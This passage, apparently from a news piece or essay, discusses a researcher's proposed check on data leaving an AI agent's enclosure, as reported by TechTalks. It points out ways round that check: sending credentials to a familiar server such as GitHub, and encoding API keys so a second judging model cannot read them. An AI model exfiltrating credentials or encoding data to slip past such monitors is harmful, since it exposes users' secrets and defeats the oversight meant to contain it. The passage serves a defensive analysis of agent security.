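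Pearl proposed a further check on data leaving the enclosure. TechTalks says the check first looks for data derived from sensitive files and blocks them if they are going to an unrecognised server. In doubtful cases, a second model judges whether the outgoing data fit the user's original request. Checking only outgoing data saves time because most of the agent's actions never leave the enclosure. But Pearl's own first attack sent the credentials to GitHub, a familiar server, so the first step as described might not block it. The second model would probably notice API keys in a pull request for a price tracker, but only if it could read them, and the script could have encoded the keys as easily as it encoded the token.
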